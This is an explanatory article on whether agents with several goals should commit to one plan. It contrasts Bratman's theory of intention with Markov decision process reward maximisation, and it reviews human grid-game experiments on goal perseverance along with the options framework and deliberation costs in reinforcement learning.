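# Should AI agents with several goals commit to one plan? Intentions compared with reward maximisation

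## What is an intention, and how does it differ from a reward?

In the philosophy of action and in artificial intelligence, an intention is a settled choice of a goal or course of action that guides what the agent thinks about and does afterwards. A desire only favours an outcome, and an agent can have many competing desires. The difference matters when an agent has several goals and cannot reach them all. It can weigh its goals afresh at every step, which is how decision theory and reinforcement learning usually describe agents. They express all the agent's desires as one reward, a number that scores what it does or brings about, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected total. Alternatively, the agent can settle on one goal, plan towards it and ignore the others until something makes it reconsider. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed a theory of this second approach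 in the 1980s, and computer scientists based the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures for agents on it.

### One agent, two restaurants

A hungry agent starts in the middle of a corridor of eleven cells, with one restaurant five steps to the west and another five steps to the east. It gains 10 points for a meal at either restaurant and loses 1 point for every step, and the first meal ends the game. The agent tosses a coin, picks the west restaurant and sets off. A gust of wind then blows it to the cell just east of where it started, so the west restaurant is now six steps away and the east one four.

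An agent that weighs both goals at every step compares 10 − 6 = 4 points in the west with 10 − 4 = 6 in the east, and turns round. An agent that has settled on the west restaurant keeps walking west and ends up with two fewer points, unless the gust makes it reconsider. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave people a grid version of this game in *Intention beyond desire*. After such a push, 35 of 50 people kept to their first destination, while none of 50 simulated reward maximisers did.

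### The reward maximiser

The usual formal model of the agent that turns round is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has four main parts:

- a set of states s, here the eleven cells, numbered −5 in the west to 5 in the east;
- a set of actions a, here a step west or a step east;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), the points the agent gets at once for taking action a in state s.

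Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. In the corridor γ is 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value function V(s) is the highest total future reward that any policy can lead the agent to expect from state s. The Bellman equation ties the values of neighbouring states together:

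V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action there plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that action might lead to. In each state, a reward maximiser takes an action that achieves this value.

Gusts are rare enough to ignore when calculating the values here, since they change the values slightly but not the ranking of the actions. The middle cell then has V(0) = 5, and the next two cells east have V(1) = 6 and V(2) = 7. After the gust, the agent is in cell 1. A step east gives −1 + 7 = 6, and a step west gives −1 + 5 = 4. This calculation does not include the agent's earlier choice of the west restaurant.

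To give the agent several goals, a designer writes a reward for each and adds them up with weights:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₙRₙ(s, a)

Each weight w sets how much a goal matters. Adding the weighted rewards gives a single number for each state and action, so the model doesn't represent the conflict between goals separately. Cheng and colleagues point out that, on this view, complicated desires require a complicated reward function but no additional mental state.

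A reward maximiser can still look committed. If the first step west had succeeded, the west restaurant would have been nearer and the agent would have kept going towards it. If the meal there had been worth 13 points, the agent would have kept going even after the gust, since 13 − 6 = 7 is more than the 6 points it would get from the other restaurant. It also doesn't get stuck like Buridan's ass, the proverbial donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay, because it breaks ties with a coin toss. Persistence by itself is therefore poor evidence of an intention. The two kinds of agent behave differently when the option they first chose becomes worse than the other, or when the two are tied again.

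### Bratman's account of intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between the intention to do something later, the further intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) starts with intentions for the future because these show most clearly what intentions are for. Intentions are parts of plans, which people use to coordinate their own activities over time and with those of others. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) develops this into a full theory.

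In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) writes that plans "pose problems of means, filter solutions to those problems, and guide action". Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of someone who decides to read a certain book today. She now has to work out how to get it, so she can think about the library and the bookstore instead of everything else she might do with the day. She rules out options that would stop her from getting the book without weighing them, though a BDI design also includes an override for exceptions that matter. When the time comes, she acts on her plan and goes to get the book.

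A desire does much less than an intention to move a person to act. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, imagines a person who wants to see a film tonight and knows that the local cinema is showing it, but stays at home with a novel, still wanting to see the film all evening. Nothing has gone wrong with the desire. If the person had intended to see the film, and the intention had lasted, we would expect at least an attempt to go.

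Intentions also have to fit together. Bratman calls a set of intentions weakly consistent if they can all go into one plan that doesn't contradict itself, and strongly consistent, relative to the agent's beliefs, if that plan can also be consistent with those beliefs. Other things equal, rational intentions should be strongly consistent. Bratman can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, even though he knows he can't do both, but it would be a mistake to intend both. A reward function is like a set of desires in this respect, because it can give points for either restaurant even though no walk through the corridor collects both meals.

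The consistency demand lets an agent pursue two incompatible goals if it doesn't intend to achieve both, as one of Bratman's examples shows. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. There is a reward for hitting either target, but the player knows that the machines are linked and will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Each shot is difficult, so playing both games raises the chance of a reward, and Bratman thinks this is perfectly reasonable. He concludes that the player doesn't intend to hit either target, since intending to hit each would mean holding two intentions the player knows are incompatible. The player has a weaker intention, such as to give each game a try. This restriction on intentions doesn't determine when an agent should settle on one goal.

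Plans are also partial, in two ways described by Bratman and colleagues. A plan can cover some hours of the day and leave others empty, and it can fix an end while leaving the means for later. Leaving the means for later keeps options open. For example, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan that leaves open how to pay for the book. The agent must still fill in the missing steps in time to carry out the plan. An MDP policy has no such gaps because it gives an action for every state, including states the agent will never visit.

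Bratman and colleagues argue that an agent has reason to work this way instead of maximising because computation takes time. They allow that an agent without limits might work out its best available action at every instant, but the world changes while a real agent is calculating. Plans reduce the calculation, but only if the agent mostly avoids reconsidering them.

A well-known objection to this argument is that limited minds may do well to follow a policy of rarely reconsidering, even though reconsidering on a particular occasion would lead to a better choice. Millgram, in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), describes the worry that anyone who sticks to the plan in such a case is a plan-worshipper. Bratman's later work adds another reason to stick to plans, which is that planning is part of how people govern their own lives. Millgram is not convinced that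 people care about self-government as much as this requires, and he points out that a battalion commander under someone else's orders has to plan coherently too. If an artificial agent's designer only wants results, the case for sticking to plans probably has to rest mainly on the agent's limited computation.

People make a related distinction in ordinary English. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, sampled sentences from a news database and found that what people "intend", "plan" or "decide" referred back to the agent in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for what they "want", "wish" or "hope". For example, a person can want somebody else to win a race, but can only intend to do something about it themselves. Reward functions are again like desires in this respect, because a designer can attach points to any event, whoever causes it. The finding concerns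 how people use these words, and Malle and Knobe set aside what the mental states really are.

### What "committing to a single plan" can mean

Committing to a plan can mean fixing the goal, fixing the steps, or making the choice irrevocable. Suppose a woman wants to read a book and finds the library shut. She goes to the bookstore if she has fixed only the goal, but waits outside the library if she has fixed the steps as well. Ulysses made his choice irrevocable by having his crew tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begged for release, so that he could not act on a change of mind about the Sirens.

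Intention theorists defend commitments that an agent can revise. Bratman and colleagues write that plans "must not have irrevocable control" over what the agent later thinks and does, because the agent made them without knowing everything that would happen. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a traveller who has booked a trip to New York for a musical when a favourite artist announces a show near Washington. The traveller may reopen the question of where to go, which Cariani calls reconsideration, and still choose New York. The traveller revises the plan only after a change of mind, and must then undo hotel and train bookings. On this view, a committed agent is less flexible than a reward maximiser but can still change its plans.

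Recent work on AI agents also makes commitment conditional. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that an agent continue through checked steps until a trigger occurs, such as new evidence, a failed precondition or too much risk. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a stricter test, which scores an agent's intention towards a goal and counts the agent as committed if the score stays high until the agent believes that it has reached the goal or no longer can. By that test, the traveller who switches to Washington was never committed to New York, because New York was still feasible. Alonso would also reserve the word "commitment" for something stronger than a bare intention. Someone who doodles in a café for no particular reason will stop for almost any reason, whereas a committed person resists at least some good reasons to do otherwise.

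### Do intentions reduce to beliefs and desires?

Some philosophers think intentions consist only of beliefs and desires. Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, explains the appeal of Robert Audi's version of this view. On Audi's account, someone who adopts an intention to mow a lawn comes to want to mow it more than to do anything else. Since desires give reasons for action, this would explain why it makes sense to act on an intention. Mintoff regards it as an open question whether the reduction works. If it does, an intention in the corridor might just be a larger number for the west restaurant.

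Ties are a problem for the view that intentions reduce to desires and beliefs. The agent wants the two meals equally and has the same beliefs about the distances before and after the coin toss, but it plans to go west only after the toss. Bratman points out that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that their desires and beliefs leave equally attractive, and that the resulting plan helps guide their later conduct. He admits that his 1984 case against the reduction is indirect, because he sketches a theory that does without it and invites the reader to find that theory plausible.

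A reductionist can reply that the toss did produce a new belief, "I am going west". David Velleman holds that an intention is a kind of belief, and *Velleman on Intention* (Holton, 2009) explains the idea's appeal. Beliefs have to be consistent, which would explain why intentions do too, and people can coordinate around what they believe they will do. Bratman objects to any such view with the case of a cyclist who plans to stop at a bookstore on the way home but knows that he tends to forget such things once he is on the bike. He intends to stop without believing that he will. It also seems possible to have the belief without the intention, as when someone wants a job and fully expects to end up taking it but has not yet decided.

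These examples are weaker evidence against a more careful reduction. According to an objection that Cariani credits to Velleman and Michael Ridge, an intention need not be identical to any single desire, but can still be made up of several beliefs and desires, such as a desire not to reopen the question. Cariani leaves the philosophical dispute unsettled and replies that it hardly matters to someone building an agent, because mere desires and intentions plausibly do different jobs in the design. That is reason enough to give intentions their own component, whatever they are made of. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) does roughly this. It defines intentions as a subset of the agent's possible desires, goals, norms and tasks, and gives each intention its own record, with a target, a priority and conditions for persisting and for ending.

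The corridor example supports part of each position. A designer can add to the state a variable g that records the chosen restaurant, give the 10 points only at that restaurant, and subtract a penalty c for changing g. After the gust, keeping g gives 4 points and changing it gives 6 − c. If c is above 2, a reward maximiser continues to the west restaurant, as the committed agent does. The reductionist is right that rewards reproduced the behaviour, but the designer had to add g, a stored choice that affects later ones, and that is much of what Bratman meant by an intention. The maximiser also still has to calculate the value of switching to the east restaurant, while the agent that filters its options skips that calculation unless something triggers the override. This difference has no practical importance when the calculation takes almost no computing power, and Cariani accepts that an agent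 with effectively unlimited computing power for its task doesn't need a separate filter.

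## How do people choose between two equal goals, compared with a reward maximiser?

People keep to the goal they first chose more often than a reward maximiser would, even when their only task is to save steps. Most of the evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who ran four experiments on ties and small setbacks, where the two kinds of agent should behave differently. The corridor with two restaurants is a simplified version of their first experiment.

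### The game and the simulated player

In three of the experiments, players used the arrow keys to move a hungry agent across a 15 by 15 grid to either of two restaurants. They were told to get there as quickly and in as few steps as possible, and promised a bonus for efficient play. The instructions didn't mention intention or commitment. Settling on one restaurant could only waste steps or make no difference, so players had no incentive to do it. Cheng and colleagues compare this design with the Stroop test, in which people are slow to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. The delay shows that people read automatically, even when reading hinders the task.

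The simulated player was an MDP whose state was simply the agent's location. It gained 30 points for reaching either restaurant and lost 1/30 of a point for every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its choices depended on Q(s, a), the total future reward it could expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It picked actions with a softmax policy:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

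The probability of an action rises with its value, and β sets how steeply. With β at 0 the player moves at random, and with a very large β it almost always takes the best action. Cheng and colleagues set β to 2.5, following earlier models of people's behaviour on grids, so that the simulated player would occasionally make mistakes, as people do. Two actions of equal value have equal probabilities whatever β is, so this noise can't bias the player towards one of two equally good routes.

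### Goal perseverance

In Experiment 1, 50 students played ten rounds each. The restaurants were equally far from the start, between 8 and 12 steps away. Players knew that every step had a 10% chance of a drift, which would push the agent into a neighbouring cell they hadn't aimed for. In the tenth round, the experimenters secretly replaced the random drifts with a rigged one. The first time a step took the agent towards one restaurant and away from the other, the rigged drift moved it one cell in the opposite direction. In questionnaires afterwards, no player reported noticing anything odd about that round.

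As in the corridor, sticking with the original goal after this drift added two steps, while switching would have added none. A player who was 10 steps from both restaurants when they first turned towards one could have switched and reached the other in 10 key presses, including the one the drift overrode.

Most players stuck with their original goal anyway, which Cheng and colleagues call goal perseverance. Some of the random drifts in the first nine rounds created similar situations. Experiment 2a, which used maps with barriers, also ended with a rigged drift, but this one left the agent equally far from both restaurants again.

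| Position after the drift | People who kept to the first restaurant | Simulations that did |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps nearer the other restaurant (rigged, Experiment 1) | 35 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Nearer the other restaurant (random, Experiment 1) | 12 of 14 rounds | 0 of 10 rounds |
| Equally near both (random, Experiment 1) | 30 of 41 rounds | 26 of 52 rounds |
| Equally near both (rigged, Experiment 2a) | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

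The top two rows are the stronger evidence against reward maximisation. In a tie, sticking with the last choice loses no reward, so a maximiser that broke ties that way would behave like most of the players. When the other restaurant is nearer, sticking wastes steps, which a maximiser would avoid.

The more steps players took before turning towards one restaurant, the more likely they were to end up there. Each extra step multiplied the odds by about 1.22. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that longer deliberation strengthens commitment. However, the analysis pooled all ten rounds, and in the nine ordinary rounds, players who turned late had fewer steps left in which a drift could make the other restaurant the better choice. This might explain part of the effect.

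### Self-binding

Experiment 2a tested whether people avoid routes that keep both goals open. Twenty students each played 288 rounds before the rigged one. Most of these rounds used maps where barriers led the agent to a fork.

In a simplified version of the fork, without barriers, a noodle bar is six cells north of the agent, and a pizzeria is three cells north and three east. Both are six steps away. A step north leaves both five steps away, while a step east leaves the pizzeria five steps away but the noodle bar seven. Cheng and colleagues would call the route north open-ended, because it leads to both restaurants, and the route east fixed-future, because it makes sense only for the pizzeria. A player who only wants the shortest trip has no reason to prefer either route.

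The players' preference depended on how far they had walked before they reached the fork. On maps where the restaurants were equally far away, they took the fixed-future path 65% of the time if the fork came after two steps, 86% after four and 80% after six. If the fork came at the start or after one step, they took it about 43% and 44% of the time respectively, which was not reliably different from chance. The simulations had no preference in any of these conditions. Cheng and colleagues call the players' behaviour self-binding, after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast.

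The players may even have given up a small advantage. Drifts happened about once per trip in this experiment too, and a player on an open-ended path can benefit from a drift towards the other restaurant. That should make the open-ended path slightly better for a reward maximiser, though the difference was too small to show up in the simulations.

Experiment 2b repeated the test online with different people and new maps, and Cheng and colleagues registered their plan in advance. The 31 people in the main group took the fixed-future path 64% of the time when the fork came after four steps, but only 34% of the time when it came immediately. This time both figures differed reliably from chance, so people who had only just started preferred to keep their options open. The researchers call this preference commitment avoidance.

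The look of the maps might have caused these preferences, for example if people habitually turned a certain way at a barrier. To check this, the experimenters gave a second group of 30 people maps with the same barriers but with each restaurant one cell further from the fork along both axes. In the example, this puts the noodle bar seven cells north and one east, and the pizzeria four north and four east. A step north or east now brings the agent nearer to both restaurants, so both paths are open-ended. This group took the path that had been fixed-future 48% of the time after four steps and 45% at the start, neither reliably different from chance. The preference disappeared, which is good evidence that the first group was responding to where the paths led.

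Self-binding also makes a player's destination easier to predict. Cheng and colleagues fed the recorded routes to an observer model, which starts by treating the two restaurants as equally likely and updates the odds after every move. It identified people's destinations sooner than the simulations'. The gap was clear from step 6 to step 11 when the fork came after six steps, and from step 4 to step 9 when it came after four. It appears at the fork because a fixed-future path reveals the destination. The observer result therefore mostly follows from the path choices and adds little separate evidence that people commit.

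### Temporal leap

Experiment 3 replaced the restaurants with dots to eat, as in the video game Pac-Man, and had no drifts or barriers. The map always had two dots. When the player ate one, the other stayed where it was and a new one appeared, so the player could go for either the old dot or the new one. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that if people plan one target ahead, they will have settled on the old dot before the new one appears. They call this a temporal leap.

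Twenty students played 315 rounds each. They mostly went for the nearer dot, as a reward maximiser would, but favoured the old one when the distances were similar. They chose the old dot 17% of the time when it was five steps further away than the new one, but chose the new dot only 4% of the time when the reverse was true. The simulations had no such bias. When the dots were equally far away, people also set off sooner for the old one, after 353 milliseconds on average compared with 405 for the new one.

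The bias was small, equivalent to about 0.84 of a step of distance. In the model that Cheng and colleagues fitted to the choices, being the old dot added 0.47 to the log-odds that a player would choose it, while each step of distance changed the log-odds by 0.56. Players had also had more time to look at the old dot, and might have worked out the way there without committing to it. That small head start could tip a close choice when people are trying to eat as many dots as they can in a fixed time.

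Results from children make the head start less convincing as a full explanation. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, gave a shorter version of the dot game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds. The six-year-olds chose the old dot 56.6% of the time, almost the same as adults (56.5%). The five-year-olds chose it 44.2% of the time, although they had had the same chance to look at it. The confidence interval for the five-year-olds runs from 37% to 51%, so they may not have preferred the new dot, but they clearly differed from the six-year-olds.

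Zhai and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. They gave the same children a second task, which showed a picture of a dog or a duck, then one of a cat or a frog. The children had to press one key if a cat followed a dog and another key otherwise. To do well, a child has to keep the first picture in mind and prepare for the second, which psychologists call proactive control. Children who scored higher on proactive control had chosen the old dot more often, with a correlation of 0.40, or 0.32 after allowing for age. The researchers conclude that children need this control to keep pursuing one goal when a new one appears, though they say showing a causal link would require an experiment that manipulates attention directly.

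### A bug or a feature?

Cheng and colleagues consider two readings of their results. Commitment could be an irrational bias, since people failed to take the shortest route across an empty grid. It could also be a useful trait that looks bad only in small games. They cite an estimate that a human life involves about 20 trillion decisions, far too many for any person or MDP to optimise. Committing to a goal might then help by saving computation, or by making a person's future predictable to themselves and to others.

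Saving computation can explain much of the players' behaviour. A player who sticks to the first restaurant doesn't have to plan a new route. A player who takes the fixed-future path can stop comparing two restaurants at every step, and one who has already planned a route to the old dot can keep following it.

In *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by giving players time to think. They repeated the rigged-drift game with a pause of two or five seconds after each drift. In both groups, only 30% of players kept to their first restaurant, compared with 70% of players without a pause. Each group had only 20 people, because recruitment was still under way, but the drop is large.

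But the pause may have done more than provide thinking time. It also replaced the map with a blank screen and broke the rhythm of the key presses. A contributor to The Brains Blog points out that an active motor plan suppresses competing ones, so an action already under way tends to continue. A pause might let that suppression fade. A five-second pause also had no more effect than a two-second one, which suggests that something other than lack of time kept the remaining 30% on course.

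Several other observations cast doubt on the idea that people commit to save computation. Cheng and colleagues note that planning on an empty grid is easy, so committing would save little. They also point out that the fixed-future path should need less planning wherever the fork is, yet people avoided it when the fork came at the start. Working out which path is which also takes some calculation, and a player who only wanted to think less could pick one at random. The children's results also suggest that keeping a commitment itself takes effort.

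Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, tried to remove almost all the planning from the task. Adults read four short stories, each with two problems to choose between, such as hungry kittens and lost kittens. One problem always took more work to solve, for example 20 mouse clicks instead of 5. Adults who saw the work before choosing took the harder task in an average of 1.14 of the four stories. Another group chose first, then learned that they had picked the harder task and could switch. They did the harder task in an average of 2.89 stories. Children aged four to six, who copied drawings instead of clicking, had averages of 1.14 and 2.81.

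In Chu and Schulz's view, a goal has value as soon as a person adopts it, because it guides what they think about and do next, so people don't reconsider a goal unless it loses its point or becomes very burdensome. In a further experiment, the adults sometimes learned that the kittens they had chosen had already got help. When they learned this, they stuck with the harder task in 0.85 of two stories on average, compared with 1.41 when they did not.

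But people may have preferred the kittens they chose. Suppose that in 72% of stories (2.89 out of 4) a person likes one option enough to do the extra clicks for it. When people choose first, their favourite always turns out to be the harder task, so they do the harder task 72% of the time. When they see the work in advance, their favourite is the harder task only half the time, so they should choose it in 36% of stories, or about 1.4 out of 4. The actual average of 1.14 is not much lower. Preference could therefore explain most of the difference between the groups, even if choosing first had no effect. It would also explain why people switched more once their favourite kittens no longer needed help. It is a less plausible explanation for the grid games, where the two destinations were alike.

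Chu and Schulz describe their study as preliminary and suggest that people may have felt a special loyalty to animals they had chosen to help. They also found no reliable effect of age, whereas five- and six-year-olds behaved differently in the dot game. This may be because the dot game shows the child a new target at the moment of choice, while the stories present both problems from the start.

The other possible benefit of commitment is predictability. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people have learned to make their intentions clear to others and keep doing so when alone, as if someone were watching. This would explain why players choose a path that reveals their destination, but only after they have had time to decide where to go. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't design these experiments to test the idea. They have since pursued it in studies with real onlookers and in *Intentional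 commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues).

### Was the comparison fair?

The simulated player could show goal perseverance only by accident. Its state contained only the agent's location, so after a drift it had no record of which restaurant it had been heading for. Cheng and colleagues present the simulations largely as a check that the maps offered the choices they intended. The experiments rule out that people maximise a reward that depends only on meals and steps, but people may still be maximising something broader.

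The reward settings also gave the two wasted steps a lot of weight in the simulation. With a discount factor of 0.9, a meal that comes two steps later is worth 19% less (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). At typical distances, the softmax policy would step back towards the first restaurant well under 1% of the time. For the students, two extra steps meant two more key presses, and everyone in the laboratory experiments received the same bonus in the end, although they had expected it to depend on how they played. An agent that gave this little weight to two steps would have switched less reliably than the simulation did. It still wouldn't have favoured its first choice, so low stakes can't explain why 70% of people stuck with theirs.

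A fairer comparison would be with the maximiser from the corridor example that stores its choice and incurs a penalty c for changing it. With c measured in steps, a penalty above 2 again makes it keep its goal after the rigged drift in Experiment 1, and any penalty above 0 is enough when the drift leaves the goals tied. This maximiser would easily reproduce goal perseverance, and it could also account for the dot game, where c would average about 0.84. Zhai and colleagues object that the new dot appears before the player has moved towards the old one, so there is no movement to undo. That is true, but the player may already have planned a route, and dropping it could still carry a penalty.

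For most people, c has to be more than 2 in one game and less than 1 in another. This difference may be reasonable, since the player in the restaurant game has already set off. But unless the theory predicts the size of c in advance, it can fit almost any amount of persistence.

Self-binding is harder to explain with a penalty for switching. A player who has picked the pizzeria can reach it by either path without switching, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer one. A penalty for keeping two destinations under consideration would explain it better, because it would apply at every step of the open-ended path. It might also fit with commitment avoidance, since an open-ended path lets undecided players benefit from lucky drifts but only gives them more to think about once they have decided. The maximiser would then need to record whether it had decided, and this record would partly function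 as an intention.

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, built a simulated player that does keep a record of its choice. It starts as an ordinary maximiser, settles on a destination once its moves have begun to point to one, and from then on earns extra reward for moves that would make the destination clear to an imagined observer. It preferred the fixed-future path after two, four and six steps, and it kept to its first destination after the rigged drift in 90% of runs, compared with 95% of people. They tuned two of its settings to match people's choices at the forks, so the close fit there is not strong support for the model. They also tested it only against the maximiser with no stored choice, so the study doesn't show whether a maximiser penalised for thinking would match people equally well.

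### From people to machines

The experiments are most relevant to machines that have to predict what people will do. Researchers often use an MDP to infer someone's goals from their movements, but Cheng and colleagues advise caution when the person has conflicting goals. A delivery robot that expects a pedestrian to change course whenever another exit becomes slightly closer will often be wrong.

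The results are a much weaker guide to how a machine should choose between its own goals. These games were designed so that commitment could never improve a player's score, so they can't show whether it helps in harder games. Replanning may also be harder for people than for a program. The simulated player's policy covers every cell, so it can change direction after a drift without new planning. If people commit mainly because replanning is hard for them, whether a machine should commit depends on how hard replanning is for the machine. If people commit mainly so that others can predict what they will do, it depends on whether anyone needs to predict what the machine will do.

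## Does a perfect reward maximiser ever need to commit?

A perfect reward maximiser never needs to commit. If an agent has the right reward function, an accurate model of the world and computation that takes no time or resources, choosing again at every step is never worse than sticking to a plan. The plan's next step is always among the actions the agent can take, so an agent that compares them all will leave the plan only for an action with a higher expected total reward.

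This answers the question for agents that choose one step at a time. But an agent can also choose a longer course of action, such as walking to a restaurant, and estimate its value assuming it will finish. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) proves that such an agent can also safely break off halfway, though this is less obvious.

### Why breaking off early can't lower the total

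An extended action, which reinforcement-learning researchers call an option, consists of a set of states where the agent can start it, a policy the agent follows while it lasts, and a termination condition β(s), the probability that it ends when the agent arrives in state s. A higher-level policy chooses an extended action, the agent follows it until it ends, and then the higher-level policy chooses the next one.

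Halfway through an extended action o, the agent can compare two numbers:

- Q(s, o), the total reward it expects if it carries on with o until o ends;
- V(s), the total reward it expects if it drops o now and lets the higher-level policy choose again.

Q(s, o) and V(s) are both calculated as if the agent will finish every extended action it starts from then on. Under the interruption rule, the agent stops o whenever Q(s, o) < V(s). Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent using this rule expects at least as much reward, from every state, as an agent that always finishes, and strictly more if there is any chance that the rule will make it stop.

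To see why, suppose one agent uses the rule only during its first extended action, o, and a twin never uses it. If chance events turn out the same way for both, they follow the same path until the rule first applies. If it never applies, their totals are equal. If it applies in state s, the first agent stops o and expects V(s) from there. The twin also expects V(s) if o happens to end in s, but otherwise it continues with o and expects Q(s, o), which is less. Using the rule once therefore can't lower the expected total.

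After that first extended action, the agent goes back to finishing everything it starts. By the same argument, it can also use the rule during its second extended action, then its third, and so on, without lowering the total. In the limit, it always uses the rule and still loses nothing. It never has to recalculate its values for this less committed way of behaving.

In the corridor with two restaurants, this rule makes the agent turn round after the gust. Sutton and colleagues give a larger example, in which an agent crosses a flat area in very short steps. The area has seven landmarks, and the agent has a controller for each one that leads it straight there from anywhere nearby. If the agent finishes every walk to a landmark, its best route takes 600 steps. With the interruption rule, it cuts the corners and takes 474. The shortest possible route takes 425 steps, but the agent can't follow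 it because it can still choose only among the seven controllers.

Sutton and colleagues call this a "nearly free improvement" because comparing two stored values takes far less computation than computing them. They analysed a single round of improvement. In *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options (TRIO)*, Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor (2014) found conditions under which repeated rounds converge to an optimum.

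Extended actions are still useful despite the theorem. In a test where the agent had to cross several rooms, Sutton and colleagues let it plan with whole walks to doorways as well as single steps. After four rounds of calculation it had nearly correct values everywhere, whereas planning with single steps alone would have reached only the states within three steps of the goal. Planning with extended actions is a separate design choice from committing to them, because an agent can get this benefit even if it reconsiders at every step and never finishes a walk it has chosen.

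### Two goals ten steps away

An exact reward maximiser can head steadily for one of several goals without storing a decision, although dithering is a common worry about agents with several goals. Suppose it stands at 0 on a line, with equally good goals at −10 and 10, and loses a point for each step. The two directions are equally good, so it picks one at random. After one step, the goal ahead is 9 steps away and the other is 11, so it keeps going and arrives after 10 steps in total.

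Now suppose its value estimates are pure noise, drawn afresh at every step. It then moves left or right with equal probability, as the simulated player in the restaurant games would with β set to 0. Let T(x) be the average number of steps it still needs from position x. One step takes it to x − 1 or x + 1 with equal probability, so

T(x) = 1 + ½T(x − 1) + ½T(x + 1), with T(−10) = T(10) = 0.

The solution is T(x) = 100 − x². From the middle, the agent needs 100 steps on average. Estimates that are only partly wrong give results in between:

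| Chance that a step goes towards the nearer goal | Average steps to reach a goal |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 90% | 12.2 |
| 75% | 18.5 |
| 60% | 38.2 |
| 50% | 100 |

An error that stays the same can be worse than one that changes. Suppose the agent believes that position 0 is 7 steps from a goal, when it is really 10. At position 1, going forward would leave 8 steps and going back seems to leave 7, so the agent goes back. It then returns to position 1, goes back again for the same reason, and never reaches the goal.

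An agent can also dither because its designer combined its goals wrongly. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a rat that wants a large cheese and a small one on the way. Its best route depends on whether it wants the blue small cheese or the pink one. Averaging the two routes may take the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones, whereas combining the goals before planning would lead it to collect all three. On the line, averaging "always go left" with "always go right" means tossing a coin at every step, which again takes 100 steps, while maximising the sum of the two rewards takes 10.

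An exact maximiser can wander in one case. If steps carry no penalty and there is no discounting, both directions are equally good everywhere, so an agent that breaks each tie at random will wander. It loses no reward by doing so, and if the designer wanted it to hurry, the mistake is in the reward function. The indecision therefore comes from an error in the estimates, the reward or the way the designer combined the goals, not from maximisation.

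Commitment works very well when the estimates are pure noise. The agent can toss a coin once at the start, stick with the result and arrive in 10 steps instead of 100. Commitment is less clearly the right choice when the estimates contain some information. Suppose the goal on the right is worth much more, and at each step the agent has a 60% chance of judging this correctly. If it chooses once and sticks with that choice, it reaches the better goal 60% of the time. If it chooses again at every step, it gets there about 98% of the time, because it combines many judgements, but it takes about 48 steps on average. An agent that can make many such estimates before it sets off could be both fast and accurate.

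### When commitment becomes useful

The argument for choosing again rests on assumptions, and commitment can become useful when any of these fails:

- **Computation is free.** If comparing the alternatives takes time or energy, an agent that compares them at every step pays for this at every step.
- **The value estimates are accurate.** The interruption rule compares Q(s, o) with V(s), and an agent that gets either number wrong may stop when it should have carried on.
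- **Preferences stay the same.** The proof scores every choice with one reward function. An agent whose preferences will change may do worse by its present standards if it stays free to choose again.
- **The goals add up to one reward.** Without a common scale, there may be no pair of numbers to compare.
- **Nobody relies on the plan.** The proof gives both agents the same transition probabilities. If others stop cooperating with an agent that may change its mind, its freedom to switch changes the world it acts in.

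In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) stop assuming that computation has no cost. They accept that a perfect agent doesn't need extended actions, since single steps are enough for the best possible policy. They then add a deliberation cost η, which the agent incurs each time it switches to a new extended action, and assume that continuing one already chosen has almost no cost.

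Longer extended actions spread the penalty for each choice, η, over more steps. If an extended action continues with probability κ after each step, and γ is the discount factor, its average discounted length is d = 1/(1 − γκ) and the penalty per step is η/d. When γκ is 0.9, d is 10, so the penalty per step is a tenth of what it would be if the agent chose at every step. If η is 0, the agent loses nothing by choosing at every step.

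### Programs that learn to stop committing

Learning programs tend to behave as the theorem suggests. In a method called option-critic, a program learns from reward alone what its extended actions should be and when to end them. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), such programs can end up switching at almost every step, because the best policy doesn't need extended actions. A penalty for switching, called a deliberation cost, discourages this and can speed up learning, but the resulting policy may be worse than the best one. Learning can also fail in the opposite way, when the program uses a single extended action for the whole task.

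The size of the switching cost is hard to choose in advance. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, note that too low a cost may not prevent constant switching, while too high a cost may keep the agent from adapting when something better comes along. They show that letting the agent learn the cost fails if it simply maximises its ordinary reward minus switching costs. For any fixed behaviour, lowering the cost can only raise that total, so the agent learns a cost of zero.

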